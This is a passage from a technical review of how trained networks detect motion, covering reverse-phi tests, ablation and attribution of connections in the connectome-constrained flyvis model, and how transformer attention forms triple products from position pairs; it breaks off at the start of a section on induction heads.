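Rideaux and Welchman tested ten networks of their 2021 design with reverse-phi motion, in which white dots on grey moved once and turned black. In both layers, the units' preferred directions reversed on average, as they do in monkeys. The networks overestimated the speed of slow reverse-phi motion and underestimated that of fast motion. To explain this, they compared moving edges with simple filters tuned to leftward or rightward motion. The difference between the filters' responses, relative to the size of those responses, grew with speed for normal motion but shrank for reverse-phi motion.

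### When inverting a grating is the same as shifting it

Inverting the contrast of a black-and-white grating with stripes of equal width has the same effect as shifting it by half a period. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows how this can make reverse-phi tests misleading.

Suppose a grating with a period of 30° moves 3.944° to the right and inverts. Inverting it is equivalent to moving it 15° to the left, so its total displacement is

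3.944° − 15° = −11.056°

The new frame is identical to one in which an ordinary grating has moved 11.056° to the left or 18.944° to the right. Any method that finds the smallest displacement between frames will therefore output leftward motion, even if it has no correlator and only matches patches of the image.

The problem is even clearer for a step of a quarter period. Adding the inversion gives ¼ − ½ = −¼, so the stimulus is an ordinary grating that moves backwards at the same speed. Dhawan tested this version on flyvis, a released set of 50 networks wired like the fly's visual system and trained to estimate image motion. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 would report the reverse direction, and 49 did. Any network that reports the motion of ordinary gratings correctly must do this, so the result gives no information about how the networks detect motion.

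If the reverse-phi stimulus is a regular grating, a mirror-symmetric reversal of an animal's steering does not prove that the behaviour relies on a correlator. *Method and software for using m-sequences to characterize parallel components* illustrates reverse-phi with a black-and-white grating, yet calls such a reversal "proof positive" of a correlator.

Leonhardt, Meier and colleagues (2017) studied the reverse-phi illusion in *Neural mechanisms underlying sensitivity to reverse-phi motion in the fly* by recording from flies and silencing cells. They found that T4 and T5, the first direction-selective cells in the fly's visual system, are sensitive to some interactions between light and dark signals. Dhawan based a three-level stimulus on their work. Every second stripe stays grey, while the others switch between black and white at each step.

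None of the 836 inverted frames in this stimulus was a shifted copy of the corresponding ordinary frame. A network that uses only the bright stripes also gets the true direction, because they reappear every two steps, 7.888° further forward. But the three-level stimulus only partly solves the problem, because it is the original black-and-white inverting grating at half the contrast, plus a flicker of the whole field. Subtracting each frame's average brightness removes the flicker, and a network that ignores the flicker can still find the backward match.

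### Reversal in flyvis and in ordinary networks

Dhawan compared flyvis with 15 convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position. These networks had between 8,161 and about a million parameters and were trained on the same task with the same film. A network counted as reversing if its output was within 45° of the direction of motion for at least three of four directions in the ordinary version, and more than 90° away from it for at least three of four in the reverse-phi version.

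The table shows how many networks reversed:

| Speed (degrees per second) | flyvis, two-level, 30° period (of 50) | flyvis, three-level, 30° (of 50) | Convolutional, three-level, 30° (of 15) | flyvis, three-level, 90° (of 50) | Convolutional, three-level, 90° (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 197.2 | 34 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 98.6 | 48 | 46 | 4 | 32 | 13 |
| 65.7 | 48 | 25 | 7 | 37 | 13 |
| 39.4 | 48 | 32 | 10 | 19 | 4 |
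| 19.7 | 48 | 37 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 7.9 | 42 | 20 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

With the three-level stimulus and a 30° period, between 14 and 46 flyvis networks reversed, depending on speed. At 98.6 and 65.7 degrees per second, 49 of the 50 networks responded correctly to the ordinary version, so a failure to detect ordinary motion does not explain the drop from 46 to 25 between these speeds. Dhawan has no explanation for it. The counts at the slowest speeds are harder to interpret, because only 30 networks at the 30° period and 13 at the 90° period responded correctly to the ordinary version.

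The two-level grating produced more reversals than the three-level one in every flyvis comparison. The two gratings also differ in contrast and flicker, so we can't tell from this comparison how many reversals came from the half-period shift.

The convolutional networks also reversed under some conditions, so the illusion doesn't require fly-like wiring. They also differ from flyvis in memory, training schedule and readout, so they are an imperfect control.

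### Stationary patterns that appear to move

In a sawtooth pattern, brightness rises gradually, drops suddenly, and rises again. Dhawan cites experiments in which tethered flies turned in response to stationary sawtooth patterns and turned much less when experimenters silenced T4 and T5.

The correlator cannot explain this response because nothing changes over time, so its two products are equal and cancel. No even-order term can explain it in a detector with left–right symmetry. Inverting a sawtooth produces its mirror image. Inversion leaves the even-order part of the output unchanged, but mirroring reverses its sign, so that part must average to zero over the pattern. The response must come from odd-order terms, such as T and U, or from a left–right asymmetry.

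Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 flyvis networks would signal motion in the fly's turning direction, with a response at least 10 percent as large as their response to a moving grating. Only three did so for each version of the sawtooth, and none did so for both. The median response was less than 3 percent of the response to the grating. No convolutional network passed either. In 36 flyvis networks, the horizontal motion signal had the same sign for the pattern and its mirror image, so the sign did not depend on which way the brightness rose.

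The networks may still compute triple correlations despite these failures. T and U have the same output for any stationary pattern, so T − U is zero for all such patterns, but it averages +1 for each of the two gliders in the first table. A network could use such a combination to detect moving triple correlations without responding to still images. Training could favour this because it penalizes motion signals where there is no motion. Dhawan considers the result consistent with this explanation but did not test it.

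Eye movements could also matter, because they make a stationary picture move across the eye. In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested networks on Rotating Snakes, a still image that people see as rotating. Most of the networks did not estimate motion consistent with human perception. Only Dual-Channel, a model inspired by human vision, estimated the expected rotation when Rosario and colleagues simulated rapid eye movements. Dhawan did not simulate eye movements, and doing so might have changed the results for flyvis.

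### The same illusion from different mechanisms

A network can produce reverse-phi even without multiplying light by dark values. For example, the thresholded unit from earlier sections, max(0, a + b − 1), outputs 1 when the left sensor's earlier value a and the right sensor's current value b are both +1, and 0 when either is −1. Subtracting the unit's mirror image from it gives a direction signal.

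For a random pattern moving right, a and b are always equal. The first unit responds half the time, and its mirror image responds a quarter of the time by chance, so the average output is +¼. If the pattern inverts at every step, a and b are always opposite. The first unit then never responds, while its mirror image still responds a quarter of the time, so the average output becomes −¼, a full reversal like the correlator's.

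A single dot on a grey background distinguishes the two mechanisms if it turns from bright to dark as it moves. The correlator's output then reverses, but the thresholded network does not respond.

An illusion is therefore evidence against mechanisms that would not produce it, but it doesn't distinguish between those that would. Before drawing conclusions from reverse-phi, a researcher should test the rival mechanisms on the same stimulus. It also helps to test several copies of a network, because networks with the same wiring can respond differently. The flyvis networks share their wiring, but only half of them reversed at 65.7 degrees per second.

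### Adversarial stimuli

A researcher can also use an algorithm to search for a stimulus that makes the network fail, instead of choosing one in advance. Dhawan adjusted every pixel of a moving grating, within a fixed limit, until the network reported the wrong direction. Making ten flyvis networks fail required a limit of 21 to 27 percent of the grating's contrast, at four contrasts from 0.05 to 0.5. The smallest convolutional networks required about 13 percent at the two contrasts with the most data, but the larger ones mostly required about as much as flyvis.

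Uniform random noise with the same limit never reversed the reported direction in 660 attempts. Adding a second grating that moved the opposite way did reverse it, but flyvis required about twice the amplitude. Dhawan suggests that the algorithm concentrates opposing motion energy where the network is most sensitive.

In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether such failures depend on pairwise correlations. They combined weights from two flyvis networks and trained a readout on the activations of the model's T4 and T5 cells to predict whether an approaching object would hit the observer. An algorithm then changed the object's surface texture until the readout stopped predicting a collision.

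The texture's unfamiliarity alone did not explain the failure. A second search, starting from the misleading texture, found another that was just as far from the training textures but restored the correct prediction. Garcia-Duran and colleagues also applied reverse-phi by periodically inverting the contrast of familiar textures. The predicted probability of a collision dropped at each inversion and then recovered.

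To look for a common cause, Garcia-Duran and colleagues applied a correlator to the input, comparing points closer to the centre of the view with their outer neighbours. Its average is positive when the image expands, as it does when an object approaches. Both the misleading textures and reverse-phi reversed this signal. The researchers then searched, without using the network, for textures that minimized the correlator's output over a delay of 80 milliseconds. The predicted probability of a collision fell to about 0.3 with these textures and stayed above 0.8 with textures that maximized the output.

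This is stronger evidence than a matching illusion, because Garcia-Duran and colleagues chose the correlation and changed it in both directions. But the search could also alter other correlations, and they tested only one trained version of each network design. Repeating the experiment while keeping the triple and higher-order correlations fixed would show how much of the failure comes from the pairwise correlation alone.

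## Testing a motion circuit by intervention in a fly-vision network

Test stimuli can show that a network's output depends on a correlation, but not which parts of the network compute it. To find those parts, researchers change one part of the network at a time and measure the effect on the output. The flyvis networks suit these tests because each unit represents an identified nerve cell in the fly, so researchers can compare the results with decades of biological research.

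### How flyvis works

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built the flyvis network from a connectome, a map of the connections between nerve cells. The map covers 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways. Most types occur once in each of the 721 columns that divide the field of view. The network has 45,669 units and about 1.5 million connections.

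Each unit has a voltage V that changes over time according to

τ·dV/dt = −V + V₀ + Σ α·σ·N·max(0, V_in)

The sum runs over the unit's inputs, and V_in is the voltage of each input unit. N is the number of synapses between the two cells, and the sign σ is +1 if the input excites the unit and −1 if it inhibits it. The connectome provides N, and data on the cells' neurotransmitters provide most of the signs. The light sensors at the front also receive the stimulus.

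Training sets the remaining parameters. Each cell type has its own resting voltage V₀ and time constant τ, which determines how slowly its cells respond. Each pair of connected types has its own strength per synapse, α. With 604 connected pairs and 65 types of unit (the large CT1 cell counts as two types), each network has 604 + 65 + 65 = 734 trained parameters.

These equations contain the components of a motion detector. A large τ delays a signal, the connections bring in signals from neighbouring columns, and the rectifier is the nonlinear step. The trained values determine which correlations the network computes.

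Lappalainen and colleagues trained each network together with a decoder, a small convolutional network that reads 34 of the 65 cell types and estimates the motion at every point. The decoder receives only the current activations, so any comparison across time must happen in the fly part of the model. They trained on clips from the animated film *Sintel* and used no recordings from flies. They repeated the training to get 50 networks with the same wiring but different parameters.

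The networks estimate motion only moderately well. Their average error, the distance between the estimated and true motion vectors, is about 5.3. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, calculated that always answering "no motion" would give an error of 5.77.

### What the wiring and the training each contributed

Lappalainen and colleagues compared the networks with recordings from 26 studies of real flies. Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to darkening. The median response across the networks had the correct preference for all 32, and the network with the lowest error got 30 right. The networks also predicted that T4 cells detect moving light edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that their input cells are not selective for direction. One clear mistake was that the Tm4 cell responded to flashes with the wrong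 sign.

In the group of networks with the lowest error, T4 cells detect motion by combining fast excitation with delayed inhibition from one side. Mi1 and Tm3 cells provide the excitation, and Mi4 cells provide most of the inhibition that differs between the two directions. When a light edge arrives from the Mi4 side, the inhibition has time to build up and cancels the excitation. This is Barlow and Levick's mechanism, without the correlator's amplification of motion in the preferred direction. T4 cells with the same preferred direction also excite each other, which strengthens their response when a large area moves together.

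To find out what the wiring contributed, the researchers trained other sets of networks with less information about it. In these networks, the signs of the connections were enough to predict light and dark preferences. Information about which individual cells connect was enough to predict how strongly T4 and T5 prefer one direction, but without the synapse counts the networks did not predict which direction. Networks given only the connections between cell types made poor predictions overall. The researchers also tested networks with the full wiring and random parameters, training only the decoder. These networks predicted light and dark preferences well but direction selectivity poorly.

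Most of these results describe medians or the better networks, and individual networks often differ from the fly. T4 and T5 each have four subtypes, one for each of four directions, which makes 400 cases across the 50 networks. Dhawan measured the preferred direction in each case with drifting gratings and found that 190 were within 45° of the fly's, compared with about 100 expected if the directions were random.

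### Removing one connection at a time

To find out which connections these networks rely on for detecting motion, Dhawan used the following procedure on the ten with the lowest recorded error:

1. Play a clip of a grating drifting in a known direction. Record M, the part of the decoder's motion estimate that points in that direction, averaged over whole cycles of the grating.
2. Choose one of the 604 connection classes, such as all connections from Mi4 to T4c cells, and replace the current it carries with something else.
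3. Play the clip again and record the new value, M′.
4. Calculate the effect, (M − M′)/M.
5. Restore the connection and repeat with the next one.

If M falls from 10 to 4, the effect is 0.6. An effect of 1 means the motion signal has disappeared, and an effect above 1 means it has reversed. A negative effect means the signal became stronger.

Dhawan ran every test three times because calculations on graphics processors can vary slightly between runs. The 20 connections with the largest effects were the same each time, but the order of connections with almost no effect was less reliable. Dhawan also repeated the procedure with a grating that inverts at each step, which produces a backward motion signal in all ten networks. In six of them, this signal was at most about 2 percent of the ordinary one, and dividing by such a small M makes some of the effects unreliable.

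### What to put in place of the removed signal

The result depends on what replaces the current in step 2. Dhawan compared three replacements:

| Replacement | What the test removes |
|---|---|
| Zero | The connection's entire current |
| Held-out mean: the average current during clips moving in other directions | The current's changes over time and any difference in its average between the tested clip and the others |
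| Current recorded frame by frame during another stimulus | The difference between the two stimuli |

Setting a current to zero also removes its constant part, which has the same effect on the receiving unit as changing its bias. In the two-unit correlator calculated earlier from its weights, changing the bias alone reversed the preferred direction. Zeroing a connection's current could therefore have a large effect even if that current never varies with the stimulus.

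A held-out mean leaves a typical constant current in place. Dhawan calculated it from six clips that moved at 90°, 180° and 270° to the tested direction, because an average over the tested clip itself can still carry information about the direction of motion. For example, the thresholded unit from earlier sections, max(0, a + b − 1), outputs 1 once when a bright dot moves right, so its average over ten time steps is 0.1, compared with 0 when the dot moves left.

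Suppose the rest of the network determines the direction only by averaging this signal over time. Replacing the signal with its own average from the same clip leaves that average unchanged, at 0.1 for rightward motion and 0 for leftward motion. The test would then give an effect of 0 for the only connection that carries the direction. Replacing the signal with its mean from leftward clips, which is 0, correctly gives an effect of 1 when the dot moves right.

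The leak gets worse when a test replaces many connections at once. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the network's behaviour while every other connection carried its average from the same clip. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, typically with four or five connections. But in 13 of those 16, no unbroken path led from a light sensor to the decoder, so the direction came from the injected averages rather than the stimulus.

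Even among the three valid replacements, only about six of the 20 connections with the largest effects were the same. Held-out means are not perfectly neutral either, because Dhawan's calibration clips were also gratings and covered only three directions.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

Testing every connection in flyvis takes 604 runs for each clip and replacement. Attribution is the alternative for larger networks, and Dhawan checked two attribution methods against the complete set of measured effects.

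Edge attribution patching multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to a connection's current by the change that the replacement would make:

estimated effect on the output = g·(c − r)

Here c is the normal current, r is the replacement and g is the gradient. In a full network, this product is summed over the connection's units and time steps. One backward pass gives the gradients for all connections, but they describe only small changes around the normal state.

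Tanaka and colleagues computed integrated gradients by scaling the stimulus. Dhawan instead started with every connection at its replacement value and restored them all to normal together in 20 steps, averaging the gradient along the way. The contributions from all connections then add up to the total change in the output, apart from small numerical errors.

The difference between the methods is easiest to see with an output of ab + c, where a = b = 1 and c = 0.8:

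| Input | Change when this input alone is set to zero | Edge attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Patching counts the product twice but correctly predicts the effect of removing any one signal. The estimates from integrated gradients add up to the true output of 1.8, but the method wrongly ranks c above a and b. It therefore predicts the effect of a single removal less accurately than patching when signals multiply, as they must in a motion detector.

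The table shows how well each method's estimates agreed with the measured effects, averaged over the ten networks and both types of grating. The rank correlation compares the order of all 604 connections by estimated effect with their order by measured effect. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The other columns show how many of the 20 connections with the largest measured effects were also in the method's top 20. Random guessing would find fewer than one on average.

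| Replacement assumed in the estimate | Replacement used in the test | Patching: rank correlation | Patching: top 20 found | Integrated gradients: rank correlation | Integrated gradients: top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 10.0 | 0.70 | 9.5 |
| Zero | Held-out mean | 0.13 | 9.7 | 0.06 | 8.8 |
| Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.87 | 13.1 | 0.48 | 10.1 |
| Zero | Other stimulus | 0.12 | 9.6 | 0.08 | 9.1 |
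| Other stimulus | Other stimulus | 0.79 | 11.4 | 0.38 | 9.8 |

Patching estimates that replaced the current with its held-out mean had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects. Estimates that replaced it with zero reached only 0.126 in the same test. For example, if a connection has a current of 10 in the tested clip, a held-out mean of 9.5 and a gradient of 0.1, the estimated effect is 1 when zero replaces the current but only 0.05 when the held-out mean does.

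Mismatched estimates were still useful for finding the most important connections. If we pick one connection at random from the true top 20 and one from the rest, the mismatched estimate ranks the first one higher 93 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the matched estimate. A researcher can use either to choose candidates for testing, though even the best method missed about seven of the top 20. The size of a mismatched estimate is not a reliable measure of the size of the effect.

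Both methods can fail at a rectifier. Suppose a unit receives excitation of 1 and inhibition of 2, so its output is 0. Removing the inhibition would raise the output to 1, but the gradient is 0 throughout, so both methods attribute no effect to the inhibition. Dhawan predicted that the methods would miss inhibitory connections more often than excitatory ones, but the results did not support this. Between 44 and 50 percent of the missed connections were inhibitory, close to their share of the true top 20.

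### Single effects do not add up to a circuit

A connection can be essential without being sufficient, because the output may also depend on many others. To test for sufficiency, Dhawan kept a chosen set of connections and zeroed the rest. The test used eight clips of gratings drifting in four directions. A set passed if, on at least six clips, the reduced network's motion estimate was within 45° of the full network's and between half and twice its size, without runaway activity.

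No small set of connections passed the test. Dhawan built sets by adding whichever connection helped most at each step, and none of the ten networks passed within 60 connections. Dhawan also tried keeping the connections with the largest measured effects, and a network typically needed 320 of the 604 to pass. When edge attribution patching ranked the connections, the typical network needed all 604.

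Dhawan got a very different answer with a less strict criterion. When a set only had to retain at least 80 percent of the output on a single clip, two to eight connections were enough. But some of the reduced networks produced more than 1,000 times the normal output, and the small sets passed on at most two of the eight clips.

Removing one connection at a time can mislead in two ways. If two connections carry the same signal and either is sufficient, removing one has no effect, so both look unimportant. If the output is the product ab, removing either input eliminates it, just as removing the only input to a simple relay would. Also removing both inputs together distinguishes the product from a sum. With a = b = 1, removing a, b or both reduces ab by 1, while the reductions for a + b are 1, 1 and 2.

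Comparing joint and single removals in this way could show which delayed signals a network combines nonlinearly, but flyvis has 182,106 pairs of connection classes, so a researcher would need to narrow down the candidates first. A joint effect that differs from the sum of the single effects would also not prove that the network multiplies the two signals, since redundant connections produce such a difference too.

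### Circuits made of cell types

Dhawan also searched for circuits made of whole cell types. Silencing a cell type removes all its outgoing connections, including those to the decoder, and the decoder gives unreliable estimates when most of its inputs are missing. Dhawan therefore ignored the decoder and measured the direction selectivity of the T4 and T5 cells directly:

selectivity = (P − N)/(|P| + |N|)

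P is the response to motion in the preferred direction, and N is the response to motion in the opposite direction. A subtype passed if it kept at least half of its original selectivity and its preferred direction changed by no more than 45°. A set of cell types passed if at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes passed.

The pathway that anatomists have identified as the fly's motion circuit was the obvious set to try, but it passed in only 4 of the 50 networks. It still did much better than random sets of the same size, which kept none of the subtypes working in 989 of 1,000 attempts.

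Dhawan then started with the light sensors, the first cells after them, and T4 and T5, and added the most helpful cell type at each step. Within 15 additions, this search found a passing set in 25 of the 50 networks, with a median of seven added types. All 25 sets included Mi1, which excites T4, and 23 included TmY15, which is not part of the standard motion pathway. The other added types varied. The search can miss cell types that help only in combination, so its failure in the other 25 networks does not prove that they have no small circuit.

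A cell can pass the selectivity test without responding normally. A cell that responds with 10 to motion in one direction and 2 in the other has a selectivity of 0.67, and so does a cell that responds with 0.1 and 0.02. For six of the networks with a passing set, Dhawan also required P − N to be between half and twice its original size. Only two of the six sets still passed. The other four preserved the preference for a direction but not the strength of the motion signal.

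A circuit's apparent size also depends on what counts as a component. In the same six networks, the search had added four to nine cell types, which together had 71 to 164 outgoing connection classes. Dhawan could remove most of these connection classes and still meet the original selectivity criterion. This left 13 to 31, in addition to 184 connections from the starting cell types. In 455 of the 615 pruning steps, no connection was clearly the best one to remove, so another run could have ended with a different circuit.

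### Silencing T4 and T5

A network that detects motion as the fly does should fail without T4 and T5. Dhawan silenced all eight subtypes and repeated the test with eight clips. Of the 50 networks, 40 still gave the correct result on at most two clips, eight did so on three or four, and two did so on six.

This does not prove that the 40 networks compute motion in T4 and T5. These cells provide 8 of the decoder's 34 inputs, and the decoder learned to combine all 34 during training, so silencing them can make its estimate fail even if other cells still encode the direction of motion. Blocking T4 and T5's output to the decoder in one test and their output to other cells in another would help distinguish the two explanations.

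The ten less affected networks must get at least part of their motion signal from other cells. One candidate is TmY3, which Lappalainen and colleagues' networks predict to be direction-selective although it receives no input from T4, T5 or any other cell known to detect motion. Nobody has shown that TmY3 supplies this signal in the ten networks.

### Whether the wiring determines the mechanism

Several results suggest that realistic wiring leads trained networks towards realistic mechanisms. In *Predicting individual neural responses with anatomically constrained task optimization*, Mano, Creamer and colleagues (2021) trained much smaller networks than flyvis to estimate the velocity of moving natural scenes. Each unit received signals from three neighbouring points, as T4 and T5 do, but training determined the time course of each signal. The units learned to separate light edges from dark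 ones, and they developed a fast central input and slower inputs on either side, as in the fly. They also responded to some stationary edges, as T4 and T5 do.

Lappalainen and colleagues tested the general idea in artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They copied the wiring of a trained network, but not the strengths of its connections, and trained the copy on the same task. The responses of corresponding units in the two networks had a median correlation of 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80 percent did. Sparse wiring, which is typical of brains, leaves training with fewer ways to solve the task.

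The wiring itself may also be efficient. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compares a network based on the fly's connectome with randomized versions on tasks such as recognizing colours and shapes. It reports that the real wiring performs best among the economical networks.

However, such comparisons can be biased against the alternatives. Liu gave flyvis a mirrored connectome, in which the inputs to every cell come from the opposite side. With the same parameters, this network computes the same thing as the original, rotated by 180°, so it needs only a decoder that accounts for the rotation. Liu calculated that it could then reach an error of 5.36, compared with 5.25 for the real wiring. With the original decoder, its error was 7.01, worse than predicting no motion. Wiring with randomly shuffled synapse positions had an error of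 5.74, so the comparison ranked a nearly equivalent network below a damaged one. The mirrored network was still behind after 20,000 more training steps.

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, examined the claim that the fly's wiring helps flyvis learn. The connectome seemed to have an advantage over random wiring when both networks started from parameters trained on the connectome. According to Liu, the advantage disappeared when both started from the same random parameters and the random wiring kept each node's number of connections. Dhiman's conclusions cover only the first 5 to 10 training steps, so they do not show whether the wiring helps over longer training.

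Even with identical wiring, training can produce opposite motion detectors. Lappalainen and colleagues found three groups of networks that differed in how their T4c cells respond to natural clips:

| T4c cells prefer | Average error |
|---|---|
| Upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
| No direction | 5.357 |

The first two groups differ in the Mi4 and Mi9 cells, which inhibit T4 from opposite sides. In the first group, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to dark. In the second group, these preferences are swapped, so a light edge triggers inhibition on the other side and T4c prefers the opposite direction. This means the antisymmetric part of the kernel has the opposite sign. The two groups' errors differ by only 0.019, about 4 percent of the better group's improvement over always reporting no motion.

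Such small differences mean that the error does not reliably indicate the mechanism. Lappalainen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between lower error and more realistic direction selectivity across their 50 networks. But Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026) retrained such networks under nominally identical conditions in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, and found that the group with the lowest error did not reliably match the fly and that small changes in performance could reorder the groups. Dhawan likewise found no association between a network's recorded error and whether the search found a passing set of cell types, or whether silencing T4 and T5 broke the network's behaviour.

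Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reached a similar conclusion from theory. They trained one network to reproduce the activity of another that had the same connections but different cell and synapse properties, and found that the wiring often does not determine the activity. According to Dhawan, they also showed that recordings from a few well-chosen cells can resolve the ambiguity. In the T4c groups, for example, measuring the preferred direction of T4c is enough to tell whether Mi4 and Mi9 have the fly's light and dark preferences.

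Researchers have every weight of an artificial network and can record every activation, so they don't need to guess its parameters. They still can't assume that a circuit found in one trained network exists in another. A single network can also have several circuits that explain its behaviour equally well. Dhawan cites Méloux and colleagues, who found this ambiguity even in networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

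## How attention correlates positions in a sequence

In flyvis, only slowly changing voltages carry information about the past. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, keeps the earlier part of a sequence available and directly multiplies activations from different positions. Its equations therefore show which products it can form. Finding out which products a trained transformer relies on is harder, because it can form far more of them than a motion detector can, and their weights change with the input.

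A transformer splits its input into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. Each position t in the sequence has a vector x_t, a list of numbers that initially encodes the token at that position. Each layer adds to this vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and then a feedforward step processes each position separately. In most language models, attention can use only the current position and earlier ones. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

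### Triple products from two positions

An attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. For the current position t and each available position s, a head computes a query–key score, x_tᵀ W_QK x_s, which measures how well the two positions match. The head multiplies each vector x_s by a second matrix, W_V, and adds up the results, giving more weight to positions with higher scores. Standard heads first pass the scores through a function called softmax. Without softmax, the output is

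out_t = Σ_s (x_tᵀ W_QK x_s) W_V x_s

Written out for a single number i of the output, this becomes

out_t[i] = Σ_s Σ_{a,b,c} W_QK[a,b]·W_V[i,c]·x_t[a]·x_s[b]·x_s[c]

Each term multiplies one number from position t by two numbers from position s, so the head computes triple correlations from only two positions. The triple detector U likewise multiplies two values from the earlier moment by one from the later. If one entry of every vector is always 1, some of the triple products reduce to pairwise ones such as x_t[a]·x_s[b], which are the products a correlator forms. Many transformers get the same effect by adding constants to the scores' inputs and to the values.

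*Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (Lai, Lim and Liu, 2024) shows that the triple products remain if the head sets negative scores to zero. The output is then a cubic spline, which is made of cubic polynomials joined together. Each polynomial applies as long as no score changes sign.

Softmax changes more. It replaces the scores z_s with positive weights that add up to 1:

weight on s = e^{z_s} / Σ_r e^{z_r}

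When the n scores are nearly equal, with mean z̄, the weight is approximately

(1/n)·(1 + z_s − z̄)

The 1 contributes the average of the vectors W_V x_s, with no products. The term z_s contributes the triple products above, each divided by n. Subtracting z̄ contributes further triple products that can span three positions, because z̄ contains the scores of all positions and multiplies the value at each one. The next term in the expansion multiplies two scores by a value, which gives fifth-order products.

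The approximation is accurate only for small differences between scores. For two positions with scores of +0.1 and −0.1, it gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45, which match the true weights to three decimal places. For scores of +2 and −2, it gives 1.5 and −0.5, while the true weights are 0.98 and 0.02. A few low-order terms therefore do not describe a head that singles out one position.

### Why kernel tables stop being practical

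A transformer with 1,000 positions of 1,000 numbers each has a million inputs, so the pairwise kernel of a single output has 10¹² entries and the triple kernel has 10¹⁸. The pairwise kernel would also omit the triple products typical of attention.

Estimating the kernels from random inputs is no easier. Matching the precision of the earlier example with 2,000 inputs would take about a billion random sequences. Gaussian noise in the token vectors also doesn't correspond to any actual text.

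A further difficulty is that the expansion depends on the input. When the scores are nearly equal, each of the n tokens has a weight of about 1/n, so the same two tokens have a smaller kernel entry in a longer sequence. The entry also depends on the other scores. If there are two equal scores, a small increase in one raises its weight by a quarter of the increase, but if the scores are +2 and −2, the weight rises by less than 2 percent of the increase. A researcher can still estimate a few chosen entries around one input, but those estimates may be wrong for another.

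Engineers run into the same growth when they replace the exponential in attention with a polynomial to reduce computation. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) shows that computation then grows linearly with sequence length but exponentially with the order of the polynomial. For queries and keys of 64 numbers, there are 4,096 second-order products, 262,144 third-order ones and almost 17 million fourth-order ones. *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026) calls such exact polynomials impractical for real models. The problem lies in writing the function as a sum of products. Lai and colleagues estimate that for 20 variables, even with only two basis functions per variable, such a sum needs about 21 million parameters, while a two-layer network needs 820.

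### Reading the two matrices separately

The triple products of one head in the example above have 10¹² coefficients, but each is the product of an entry of W_QK and an entry of W_V, and these matrices have only a million entries each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) used this to interpret small transformers that had attention but no feedforward steps.

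For a model with one layer, Elhage and colleagues translated both matrices into tables about tokens. The first table gives the score between every current token and every earlier token. The second shows how each earlier token changes the probability of every next token when the head attends to it. Together the tables describe patterns of three tokens, such as "keep" earlier in the text, "in" at the current position and "mind" as the next word. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read in full. They searched for the largest entries and found that most heads mainly copied earlier tokens to places where they were plausible.

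The split into two tables limits which triple correlations a head can represent. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the first table only matches "keep" with "in" and "at", and the second only links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the tables, a sign that the network has approximated a three-way dependence with a product of two-way ones.

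Elhage and colleagues separate the two tables' effects in a running network by recording the attention weights, then running the model again with those weights held fixed. This makes the output of an attention-only model a linear function of its tokens. Like Tanaka and colleagues' effective weights, the fixed attention weights hide the multiplication between positions, which a researcher still has to explain.

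Deeper models are harder to interpret because later heads compute their scores from vectors that earlier layers have changed. Feedforward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, add more nonlinear functions.

### Where the delay comes from

The formula for a single head does not depend on the delay between positions. Shuffling the earlier tokens would only reorder the terms in the sum over s, leaving the output at position t unchanged, so such a head can detect that a token occurred earlier but not when it occurred.

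Transformers therefore add information about position. One method gives each position a pair of numbers from a wave, (cos ωt, sin ωt). Rotating the pair for position t back by one step turns it into the pair for position t − 1. If W_QK performs this rotation, the part of the score that comes from position is

cos(ω(t − 1 − s))

The attention score is largest at s = t − 1, the previous position. A single wave would give an equally large score one full period earlier, so sinusoidal position encodings combine waves of many frequencies. Elhage and colleagues use this argument to explain how one-layer models acquire heads that give most of their weight to the previous token. Rotary encodings, a common alternative, rotate the queries and keys so that the score depends directly on the distance between two positions. A third method learns a number for each distance and adds it to the score.

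With the third method, the delay is more precise when the previous position gets more of the attention weight. If the previous position has a score of δ and the other n − 1 positions have scores of 0, softmax gives the previous position a weight of e^δ/(e^δ + n − 1). With 256 positions, the weight is 37 percent for δ = 5 and 92 percent for δ = 8. With 1,000 positions, δ = 8 gives only 75 percent, so the same head delays less precisely in a longer sequence.

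A previous-token head acts as a delay of one step. It copies information about the token at t − 1 into the vector at t, where later layers can combine it with the current token. Two such heads in successive layers give a delay of two steps. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and they suggest that chains of heads may produce the two-step delay instead. But in the two-layer model they examined most closely, removing the contribution of all such chains had little effect on the predictions.

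### The induction head

When a text contains "A B" and A appears again, B is a good guess for the next token. Two heads in different layers can make this prediction:

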